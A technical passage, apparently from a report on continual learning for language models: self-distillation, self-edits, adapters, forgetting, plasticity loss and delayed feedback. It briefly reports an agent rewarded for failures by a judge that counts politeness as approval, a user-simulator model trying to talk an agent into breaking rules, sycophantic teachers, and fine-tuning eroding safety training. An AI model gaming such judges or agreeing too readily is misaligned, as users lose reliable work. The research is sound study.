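The model predicts each block of the document before it trains on that block, so it can't lower the error by memorising the answers. In a toy network with no other memory, the inner updates alone barely helped, but adding the outer training let the network predict almost as well as one that could consult every earlier token.

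The largest model had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. It predicted text slightly better than a comparable ordinary model, and this advantage stayed the same as inputs grew to 128,000 tokens. At that length, it processed the input 2.7 times faster than the ordinary model. But training was 3.4 times slower on 8,000-token documents, and most pretraining uses short documents like these.

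The new model also loses exact details. When a pass key was hidden in 128,000 tokens of text, the ordinary model retrieved it 99% of the time and the new model 6% of the time. An agent would still need notes to quote an order number from last week.

Nothing persists after the session, because the next input starts from W₀. A developer could save the updated weights, and Tandon and colleagues cite a robot experiment in which the gains were much larger when the weights carried over, but they didn't try this with language. One problem with saving the weights is that the inner update makes the model better at predicting what happened, whether or not it was desirable. After a session in which an agent kept editing the wrong file, the model would mainly be better at predicting that the agent edits the wrong file.

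### How self-distillation works

Self-distillation uses feedback to work out what the model should have done. CARE trained its customer service agent this way. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, describe a general version:

1. The model answers a question without help.
2. Feedback arrives, such as an error message, a failed test or a user's correction.
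3. A copy of the model receives the question and the feedback, then goes through the original answer. It writes nothing new. At each position it only calculates how probable every possible next token is, given the feedback.
4. Training moves the weights so that the model's own probabilities, without the feedback, come closer to the copy's.

The model without feedback is the student and the copy with feedback is the teacher. The loss adds up the difference between them over the whole answer:

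$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Here x is the question, f is the feedback, and y is the student's answer up to the current token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The teacher's probabilities are held fixed during training because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore feedback.

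In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the user replies that n should not be included. Suppose the two copies give these probabilities (invented for illustration) for what follows `range(1, n`:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | ln(teacher ÷ student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.50 |
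| `)` | 0.1 | 0.8 | +2.08 |

The loss on this token is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15. If an update moved the student's probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the loss would fall to about 0.23. On a token like `return`, the feedback hardly changes the predicted probabilities, so the loss is close to zero and the weights barely move.

With a single reward at the end of the task, GRPO would give every token in this answer the same low score, including the correct ones. Imitating a corrected transcript teaches the model the right code, but also teaches it to copy the transcript's wording and layout, which had nothing to do with the mistake. And because someone else wrote the transcript, the model gets no practice in the situations that its own habits lead to.

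To test how much of the benefit came from locating the mistake, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the teacher's scores over each answer, so that every token got the same score, as in GRPO. This still beat GRPO, and scoring tokens separately did even better, so both the content of the feedback and the precise location of the error helped.

### Results with feedback and demonstrations

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 131 problems from programming contests. Self-distillation raised its accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%. GRPO reached 41.2%, which self-distillation matched with a quarter as many attempts. The model practised on the same problems it was tested on, although the final test included extra hidden checks. The result is good evidence of faster learning, but weak evidence that the model would do better on new problems.

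The advantage was smaller on new questions in science and tool use, where the average was 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO. In these tests, the feedback on a failed attempt was one of the model's own successful attempts at the same question, which a live user wouldn't normally supply.

The experiment most relevant to deployment used nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, even in 64 attempts. The model worked on one problem at a time and learned from the error messages. Within 2,750 attempts, it found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model. Keeping the feedback in context succeeded only 35.6% of the time, perhaps because the context filled up after about 1,000 attempts. Changing the weights therefore made better use of a long series of failures than keeping them in context did. The teacher could hardly ever solve such problems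 itself at the start, but it was still useful because it only had to recognise which steps looked wrong.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give the teacher an expert's answer instead of feedback, while the student sees only the question. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right call 42% of the time without the expert's answer and 100% of the time with it, so it made a good teacher when given the answer. The student learned three skills one after another without losing the earlier ones, which supervised fine-tuning on the same answers failed to do.

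They also taught the model facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent to be in its pretraining data. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
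| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation performed nearly as well as putting the right article in the model's context. The comparison favors context, because the experiment always supplied the right article. However, if a search can find the article, adding it to a database takes far less compute than training. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, and four times as long.

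Users' corrections are usually short and don't explain the reasoning behind them. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a similar case by training a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical answers that didn't include any reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning shortened the model's reasoning and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation instead raised accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, because the teacher still reasoned at length in its usual way.

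The method needs a model that can use its context well. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but scored four points higher with 7 billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion. Hübotter and colleagues also found that gains grew with model size, and that self-distillation did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Frontier models may therefore benefit more, though neither group tested one.

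### Models that write their own lessons

Further pretraining on the disaster articles taught the model very little. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, using short passages from SQuAD, a reading test. Training Qwen2.5-7B on a passage raised its accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5% when it answered questions about the passage without access to the text.

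SEAL trains a model to write better training material for itself. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of things that follow from the passage. A temporary copy of the model trains on the list and then answers the questions. SEAL rewards the self-edits that raise the score most, so the model learns to write self-edits that work well for training it. Training on the model's first self-edits gave 39.7% accuracy, which rose to 47.0% after two rounds of this process. Training on material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%.

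A self-edit can also choose training settings. Given a few examples of a visual puzzle, a 1-billion-weight Llama model chose how to rotate or flip them to make more examples, and what learning rate to use. Practice raised the share of self-edits that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%. But the test had only eight puzzles, all chosen because the model could solve them with the right settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including the software around the model.

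SEAL would be hard to run on deployment experience. It needs questions with known answers to calculate the reward, and training and testing a copy of the model for each self-edit takes 30–45 seconds. A round with 50 passages and five self-edits for each would take two to three hours if the copies ran one at a time. The model also did worse on earlier lessons as Zweiger and colleagues added new ones.

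Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft removed the need for known answers in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*. In their method, the deployed model reads records of its own sessions and writes down general lessons. Self-distillation then moves these lessons into the weights. The student reads a recorded session up to some point and writes the next reply, and a teacher that also sees the lessons scores that reply. The developer needs the records but not access to the customer's systems, and no one has to calculate a reward. The developer then deploys the updated model, and the cycle repeats.

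The team tested this on two small text games, without real users. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3×3 grid with two holes, and in Sokoban it pushes a box onto a target. The models had to work out the rules for themselves. These were the success rates in the first cycle:

| Game and model | Material | At the start | Material in context | After training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Raw session records | 7.5% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
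| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | The model's own lessons | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Lessons from Qwen3-4B | 7.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | The model's own lessons | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |

Training on raw records again barely improved the model, so a developer can't rely on stored sessions alone. The lessons helped more when trained into the weights than when provided in context, and additional cycles brought further gains. By the third cycle, the smallest model's replies in Frozen Lake were also about 30% shorter.

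The small model learned more from its own lessons than from a larger model's, whereas in the bank study described earlier, Mistral Large did better with Claude Sonnet 5's rules than with its own. This may be because any model can follow a rule about which form to submit, while a game strategy can be too hard for a weaker model to carry out. The models in the game experiment are very weak players, and the experiment doesn't show how much a frontier model would gain.

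### Updating a model in service

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a service that trains an agent while it works. A company connects its agent by changing one line of code, and the agent then uses what looks like an ordinary chat interface. The service stores each session, trains in the background and loads the new weights into the running model. It changes only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen model.

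Each situation occurs only once, so CLaaS can't compare several attempts at it as GRPO does. Instead, it reuses each session for many updates to learn more from it. With an ordinary policy gradient method, results improved as reuse increased to 25 updates, but at 50 training became unstable because the data was too old, while self-distillation still worked.

The test used Qwen3-8B and 100 scenarios. The model had to follow a set of complicated rules while another model, posing as a user, tried to talk it into breaking them and changed tactics as the defence improved.

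| Method | Success on scenarios still to come | Final success on all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% |
| Past examples in context | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The middle column is the better test of learning, because by the end the model had practised on all the scenarios. Its score of 61.2% suggests that the model learned something general about resisting such users. The comparison with context is less convincing, because Fallah and colleagues gave the unchanged model past examples rather than written lessons, and the bank study suggests that written lessons can help a great deal. Every session was also scored by an automatic check, which most real conversations lack.

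### Limiting a correction to where it applies

A service that learns from real users must also decide how widely to apply each correction, such as the earlier request to make a pasta recipe vegan. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into separate points and sort them before training.

Some points are requirements that any good answer to the original request must meet, such as getting a fact right. The model learns these through self-distillation, so that they become part of its normal behaviour. Other points are preferences that a good answer need not meet, such as using an analogy from cooking. A second adapter handles these by reading the request and the draft answer, then either leaving the draft alone or asking for a specific change. The system ignores points that are unclear, contradictory or unrelated.

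The second adapter's input doesn't identify the user, so it can learn when a kind of change tends to suit a request, but not that a particular user is vegan. Retaining facts about individual users still requires memory.

Li and colleagues first trained on feedback from simulated users and tested on new requests. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
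| No training | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| DPO | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Self-distillation on whole messages | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| Selective updates | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Only the selective method clearly helped. Four memory systems did worse than no training, which fits the earlier finding that memory helps less when new tasks differ from old ones.

They then trained on 15,000 logged conversations with real users. Ministral3-14B gained 3.8 points on a test of following instructions and 2.5 on a test of general answer quality, but only 1.1 on new requests from the same collection of conversations. One reason is that less of the real feedback was usable. A separate model judged 50.4% of it specific and relevant enough to act on, compared with 97.0% of the simulated feedback. Results from simulated users, including those from CLaaS, may therefore be better than a developer would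 see in practice.

Even this wasn't a live test, because the users had reacted to ChatGPT's answers and never used the trained models. CARE is the only self-distillation system covered here with reported results from serving customers.

The second adapter also had to learn when to leave a draft unchanged. When Li and colleagues trained it only on drafts that needed changes, the instruction-following score fell to 57.6%, about eight points below the untrained model's, probably because the adapter kept changing answers that were already right.

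### When the teacher is wrong or unhelpful

Self-distillation has no independent check on the teacher. If a user insists that correct code is wrong, and this leads the teacher to give that code a lower probability, the student will learn to do the same. A model that agrees too readily with its users would be an especially bad teacher. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that a model may fail to learn from misleading feedback. In Li and colleagues' tests, training on whole messages left Ministral3-14B slightly worse than before, even though nearly all of the simulated feedback was usable.

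Where a verifiable reward exists, it could provide the missing check. Hübotter and colleagues found that combining the two signals helped a model with 0.6 billion weights but slightly hurt one with 8 billion.

Training can also fail if the teacher is always an exact copy of the latest student, because each of the student's errors makes the next teacher worse. In the programming experiment, training with such a teacher eventually broke down. Accuracy peaked at 36.1%, versus 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start and about 50% with one that was slowly updated toward the student.

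Hints can also leak into the answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that students sometimes began with "Based on the text..." when they had no text, because the teacher had been given one. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this, though they call it a heuristic. Leaked facts would be harder to notice than leaked phrases. CARE guards against leaked facts by banning corrections that use later information.

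Long tasks are also difficult because the teacher judges each step in light of everything the student did before it. Suppose the student opens the wrong file at step 3 and works on it for another 50 steps. The teacher can mark step 3 as a mistake. But by step 20 the record is full of work on the wrong file, and the teacher may rate the next edit to that file as just as likely as the student did, which leaves the student nothing to learn from that step. The teacher may instead favour turning back, which teaches the student to recover but not how to do the rest of the task properly, since the record contains no work on the right file.

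It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Hübotter and colleagues leave long agent tasks to future work, and Dong and colleagues used games of at most five turns. CARE avoids the problem by training only on the first wrong decision, but this means it learns only one lesson from each session, however long.

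## Forgetting, declining capacity to learn, and the cost of separate weights for each user

A model that keeps updating its weights from experience can lose abilities it already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. It can also get worse at learning new ones, which is called loss of plasticity. For example, a model trained on French and then on German might get worse at French because of forgetting, and loss of plasticity might make it learn Portuguese more slowly than it would have at the start.

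Forgetting happens because different abilities share weights. Training a model on German changes whichever weights reduce the error on German text, including many that the model also uses for French, and without French in the data, nothing corrects the changes that make its French worse. Developers can mix old data into the training, a method called replay, but the more a model has learned, the more old data they have to include.

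The cause of plasticity loss is less settled. A new network starts with small random weights, so its units (artificial neurons) respond to inputs in many different ways, and training can build on the useful responses. Long training often makes the weights larger and the units more alike. Some units become dormant, meaning they output almost nothing for any input, which leaves the network fewer working units for learning the next task.

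### Networks that stop learning

The best-known evidence that networks' capacity to learn can decline comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a Nature paper that Richard Sutton co-wrote. It trained image networks on a long series of equally hard tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks got up to 88% of test images right in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

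In another test, a network learned 100 kinds of image, five at a time. It ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. Forgetting could not explain the gap, because the network kept training on the old kinds as it learned new ones. A simulated ant trained to walk by reinforcement learning improved for about 3 million time steps, but its performance then collapsed even though its surroundings had not changed.

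The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing the least useful units during training. It tracks how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

Here u is the unit's usefulness, h is its current output, and the w's are the weights on its outgoing connections. The algorithm gives the unit with the lowest u new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect until training changes those outgoing weights. Because new units start with a usefulness of zero, the algorithm exempts them from replacement for a while. In the 100-class experiment, the algorithm replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared. Penalising large weights, a standard technique, also helped in many of the tests.

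### Plasticity in language models

The Nature study did not include language models, because testing them systematically would have cost too much. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) has since tested small ones, with 5 to 314 million weights, by repeatedly training them on eight languages in turn. After each cycle, the paper measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. At first, training on the other languages helped most of the models learn it. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly, though the changes were small. Three of the models also trained on all eight languages mixed together, and they lost plasticity too.

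Larger models lasted longer. With P weights, the decline began after about T blocks of 5 billion tokens:

$$T = 1.3\times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

This gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights. For a trillion weights it gives about 540 trillion tokens, 36 times as many as Llama 3 was trained on. The second estimate is very rough because it extrapolates to a model 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment, but it suggests that pretraining alone won't soon use up a frontier model's plasticity.

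Training after pretraining can reduce plasticity much faster. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model on the same maths solutions for either 2 or 32 passes. The two versions scored about the same on a maths test (15.2% and 15.8%), but later reinforcement learning improved the 32-pass version much less. That version had become extremely confident in its choice of each token, which may be part of the problem because reinforcement learning needs varied attempts. Averaging its weights with those of the original model, and resetting the neurons most responsible for the overconfidence, made later reinforcement learning work better.

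Reinforcement learning can also reduce a model's capacity to learn. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) used it to train a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights on maths and then on fact-checking. The model's accuracy on fact-checking fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. They also tried alternating the weight updates with automatic rewriting of the model's instructions, so that the instructions could hold some of the maths-specific lessons. The model then learned fact-checking almost as well as one with no maths training.

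Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues name continual backpropagation as a possible remedy for language models but did not test it on them. *FIRE* (2026) reports that a different way of partly reinitialising the weights helped a GPT model with 100 million weights. Resetting all the weights did worse than resetting none, because the model lost everything it had learned.

### Changing fewer weights

One way to limit forgetting is to change fewer weights. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves each large weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

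$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n, where the rank r is a small number such as 16. Training changes r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. But the product BA still affects every input that passes through W, so an adapter can disturb old abilities too.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to change only weights that the model rarely uses for other knowledge. They replaced one layer of a model with a table of a million memory slots, of which each token uses a small number. To add a new fact, the method compares how often the model uses each slot for that fact and for ordinary text, then updates only the 500 slots most specific to the fact. Slots that help with English grammar, for example, are active in almost all text, so the method leaves them unchanged.

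Researchers taught models with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, then tested them on a separate set of questions, NaturalQuestions. Their NaturalQuestions scores fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse updates. The models learned the new facts at least as well with sparse updates as with the other two methods. Developers may not need to pretrain a new model to use sparse updates, since *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to existing models and also found little forgetting.

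These are good results for facts, but a search tool can already supply facts. Lin and colleagues say they still need to show that the method works on larger models and for skills such as coding. A coding skill may not fit into a few hundred slots as easily as a fact does.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

How much a model forgets depends on the training method as well as the number of weights changed. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions and tool use, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. At the same score on the new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of its performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the fine-tuned model lost much more.

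The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models' answers on the new task, which explained 96% of the variation in a toy experiment and 71% in language models. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting poorly.

On-policy training tends to keep this distance small because it only reinforces answers that the model already gives. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the original model gives A 30% of the time, B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. In an idealised case, reinforcement learning raises the probabilities of both correct answers in proportion and ends at 75% A and 25% B. Fine-tuning on examples that all use B ends at 100% B. Both models are always right, but the first model's divergence from the original is ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92, and the second's is ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30.

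The advantage depends on the final model rather than the training method, so other methods can achieve it too. In the toy experiment, supervised fine-tuning on answers chosen to minimise the divergence forgot even less than reinforcement learning. Self-distillation also trains on the model's own answers, which probably helps explain why it preserved earlier skills.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) confirmed that reinforcement learning forgets less in models of up to 8 billion weights, and traced this to on-policy data. Generating new answers just once per pass through the training set still greatly reduced forgetting, while using only the original model's answers did not. This is encouraging for a developer like Cursor, which trains on data that is a few hours old.

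How far a model moves during training only partly explains how much it forgets. In a small test with a different measure of distance, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found two models that had moved almost equally far but kept 83% and 95% of their earlier performance. The maths model that could no longer learn fact-checking also shows that reinforcement learning can leave a model with little ability to learn new tasks, even if it usually causes less forgetting.

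A model can forget its safety training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school maths and found that their safety and helpfulness scores fell as the models moved further from their original versions, though larger models lost less.

### When learning from users makes a model worse

Most of these experiments used correct training data. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens over weeks of updates when some of the training data is wrong. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights shopped for a simulated user in a simulated online store. Each night it trained a LoRA adapter on new attempts that a judge had accepted as successes, along with recent earlier ones. The study ran 127 of these simulations, some covering a simulated year.

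When the model's work was judged against the true outcome, its score rose from about 13 to 63 out of 100 in two weeks, and it stayed near that level in a year-long run. When the model judged its own work, its score averaged 55 after one week and 27 after two. In a longer test where it also received the user's comments, its score averaged 5 after a year. Adapters designed to preserve earlier learning did not stop the decline.

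Kongsilp then had a separate model score the agent's attempts from the users' reactions. One version scored politeness as approval. In one case it gave full marks to an attempt in which the agent had bought nothing, after the user thanked the agent warmly for trying and left. Three of the five runs with this version collapsed after the first night and never recovered, because each had so few lessons that one to three bad ones made up much of the training.

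A better reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five runs scored 53–60 after two weeks but fell to 9–22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the runs that used the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline, and suggests testing this by limiting a run with true outcomes to two lessons a day.

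In a customer service test, users couldn't see whether the agent had made the right change in the company's database, so they thanked it for failures, and 80% of the accepted lessons were wrong. With these lessons, the success rate of a model with 1.7 billion weights fell from 23% to 4%. With only correct lessons, it still fell to 13%. About three quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, and success at phone support, which the model never practised, dropped from 32% to 10%. Developers therefore have to balance lessons across skills as well as check that they are correct.

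The experiments used very small models and simulated users, and in the shop the models mainly learned to complete a purchase, not to choose better products. A stronger model would probably judge its own work better. But the experiments ran much longer than most studies of self-training, and several runs that looked successful after one or two weeks failed later.

### What private weights cost

Each simulated user in Kongsilp's study had a private adapter, which is cheap when the model is small enough to run on one chip. Large models are cheaper to run when users share them. The chips have to read the weights from memory to generate each token, and one read can serve a batch of users only if they all use the same weights.

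A private copy of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up:

$$10^{12} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 2 \text{ terabytes}$$

For an adapter, take a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, or about 67 million weights. At rank 16, its adapter has 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers, which is 1/256 as many. In the same proportion, an adapter for the whole model takes up:

$$\frac{10^{12}}{256} \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 7.8 \text{ gigabytes}$$

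The last column below assumes that the chips have to read all the weights once to generate the next token for 64 users.

| Arrangement | Private storage per user | Data read for 64 users |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | None | 2 terabytes |
| Shared model with private adapters | 7.8 gigabytes | 2.5 terabytes |
| Private copies | 2 terabytes | 128 terabytes |

Giving each user a full copy of the weights requires reading about 50 times as much data as giving each user an adapter. Loading one user's full copy over a 100-gigabit network would take 160 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for an adapter.

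Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI progress, argues that continual learning will first take a form that suits these economics. Nesov expects the first products to change perhaps a hundredth as many weights as the full model has, or fewer, so that providers can keep batching requests. Adapters could probably do almost as well as full updates. Long context also works with this setup, because each user's keys and values are already stored alongside the shared weights. The 7.8-gigabyte adapter uses as much memory as about 24,000 tokens of context in the Llama model discussed earlier. Nesov makes one exception for a large team of agents working on a single problem for one customer, which could fill a whole batch and so justify its own full set of weights.

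Nesov also distinguishes long context from learning a particular job. A very long context that works well may arrive sooner, but learning to do an unusual job well would probably take reinforcement learning on the job's obscure details. If so, long context, the cheapest form of continual learning, would leave out much of what Patel wants from continual learning.

### What to share and what to keep private

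An adapter has more than enough capacity to store one user's facts. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) measured a memory capacity of about 3.6 bits per trainable weight. If that holds for the adapter above, it could memorise about 1.8 gigabytes, over 30 times the 55 megabytes of text in Patel's six months of work. The harder problem is that one user supplies few lessons, and Kongsilp's runs show how much damage a single wrong lesson can do.

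Shared updates, unlike separate weights for each user, let a developer pool corrections from millions of users, discard the doubtful ones, and teach the model skills that most users need, such as diagnosing a failed test. But they are poorly suited to teaching the model one company's refund rule, because it could apply the rule to other companies' customers or reveal it to them.

For isolated local facts, written notes are usually better than either kind of update, because they need only a single example and carry over to a new model. Private adapters make more sense for skills that are hard to write down and that someone practises often enough to provide reliable lessons. A company with thousands of employees probably meets those conditions better than an individual does, and it could also spread one adapter's cost across them.

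## Waiting for real-world results

A company with thousands of employees can give a model many tasks to learn from at once, but it can't get the results of each task any sooner. If a customer takes three months to decide on a purchase, the developer has to wait three months to learn whether the model's sales pitch worked. More compute lets the model write the pitch faster, but it doesn't speed up the customer's budget meetings, a court's calendar or a patient's recovery.

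### Parallel experience and successive updates

A developer can have a model hold a million sales conversations at the same time and train on all the results together. Each update then has more data behind it. But the developer gets no more successive updates, in which the model changes, acts differently and learns from what happens next. The number of those depends on how long the whole cycle takes, from an action to a new model that has learned from its result:

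| Length of cycle | Successive updates a year | Time for 7,400 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1,752 | 4 years |
| 1 day | 365 | 20 years |
| 7 days | 52 | 142 years |
| 30 days | 12 | 608 years |
| 1 year | 1 | 7,400 years |

Cursor's cycle for Composer takes five hours, and the longest run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* is 7,400 updates. A developer may need far fewer updates. Keeta's customer service agent caught up with GPT-5.4 after five rounds of training, which would take five months if each round waited 30 days for outcomes and five years if each waited a year.

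Starting new conversations every day doesn't remove the limit. After the first month, results come in daily and the developer can update the model daily, but each result reflects the model from 30 days earlier. If Monday's update makes the pitch too pushy, the first evidence of lost sales arrives about 30 updates later.

Larger batches can't fully make up for having few updates. More results give a more precise estimate of which way to move the weights, but that direction is only reliable near the current weights. If the average reward near those weights follows roughly a parabola, and the developer picks the best step size, the expected gain from one update on B outcomes is:

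$$\Delta(B) = \frac{\Delta_{\max}}{1 + B_0/B}$$

Here Δmax is the gain if the data contained no noise, and B₀ is the number of outcomes at which noise halves the gain. If B₀ is 10,000, then 10,000 outcomes give 50% of the maximum gain, 90,000 give 90% and 990,000 give 99%. Another ten million outcomes would add less than one percentage point. The developer has to change the model and wait again to find out what works after the change. A large batch is more useful if copies of the model try many different approaches or work on many kinds of task.

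### Longer tasks also slow training

Even when an automatic check is instant, the model has to finish the task first. *Heddle* (2026) measured a coding task in which the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median. *QwenGyre* (2026) deals with attempts that last hours, use about a million tokens, and include hundreds of steps that depend on earlier ones. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so one slow attempt delays its whole group.

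*Li²SAO* (2026) avoids this wait by using a learned estimate of the expected reward in place of the group's average. Its coding experiment limits each attempt to an hour and makes 200 updates. If every update had to wait for a new hour-long attempt, training would take more than eight days. With ten-hour attempts, it would take 12 weeks.

Some research tasks already take much longer. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an agent that worked for ten days to reproduce a published machine learning result, while the person in charge checked in once a day. If each training update had to wait for an outcome like this, a model could be updated only about 36 times a year, even though the whole experiment ran on computers.

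Cursor expects to face the same problem. Most of Composer's users respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues think agents will increasingly work in the background for several hours at a time. Feedback would then come less often, but they expect it to be clearer because the user would judge a finished piece of work.

### Outdated data and uncertain causes

By the time a delayed result arrives, the developer may have updated the model many times. If the developer updates it every five hours, a result that takes 30 days to arrive comes from a version 144 updates old.

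Experiments have produced different limits on how old the data can be before accuracy falls. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO's accuracy hardly changed when a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on answers up to about 64 updates old, but it fell when the limit rose to 128. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model lost accuracy much earlier, with every algorithm tested, as the number of updates on each batch of answers rose from 4 to 16.

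Old data still contains useful lessons. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the damage from training on it to updates that make tokens less likely when the current model already rarely produces them, a problem similar to the one Cursor's Tab had with old data. The agent in the ten-day experiment found that training collapsed when the data was too old, but stayed stable with a correction for the difference between the old and new models. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler remedy, ignoring the tokens in a long attempt that are too old and training on the rest.

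These corrections can only account for changes in the model, not for changes in the world, such as a competitor cutting its prices while customers were deciding.

Delay also makes it harder to tell which action caused the result. A sale that closes after six months may follow a hundred messages. Suppose 100 independent decisions matter equally and nothing else affects the sale. The correlation between any one decision and the outcome is then 1/√100, or 0.1, and it takes about 400 outcomes to distinguish that from chance. With ten decisions, it takes about 40. In practice, a long delay leaves more time for unrelated events to affect the outcome, which raises both numbers.

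### What delay costs in theory

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows how much reward a learner loses by waiting for feedback. It measures the loss as regret, the difference between the learner's total reward and what the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

If outcomes always follow the same probabilities, delay adds a limited amount to the regret. The learner makes some poor choices while it waits, but a late result is just as informative as a prompt one. If outcomes can change in any way, even as if an opponent were choosing them, delay can multiply the regret. For this case, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of a learner. Each copy waits for the result of its last decision before making another, and other copies make the decisions in between. As a result, each copy learns from only a fraction of the results.

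Here n is the number of decisions, R₀(n) is the limit on regret without delay, G is the largest number of results outstanding at once, and c is a constant:

$$R_{\text{stable}} \le R_0(n) + cG, \qquad R_{\text{changing}} \le (G+1)\,R_0\!\left(\frac{n}{G+1}\right)$$

For illustration, take R₀(n) = √n, c = 1 and 99 outstanding results:

| Decisions | Regret without delay | With delay, stable world | With delay, changing world |
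|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 199 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,099 | 10,000 |

In the stable world, the loss from delay soon becomes relatively small, while in the changing world the regret stays ten times as high. Most real work probably lies between these extremes. Human biology changes little during a clinical trial, but a market can change a lot during a sale.

G is measured in decisions rather than days. A model that makes 1,000 pitches a day and waits 30 days for each result has about 30,000 pitches awaiting results, and one that makes 10,000 a day has about 300,000. Gathering experience in parallel therefore supplies more data, but the model also makes more decisions before it can learn from any of them.

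### How advertising systems handle late purchases

Someone may click on an advert today and buy the product three weeks later. If the system immediately counts the click as a failure, it undervalues products that people take time to buy. If it waits three weeks, it learns from old data.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe a system at Kuaishou that avoids this choice by predicting separately whether a purchase will happen and how long it will take:

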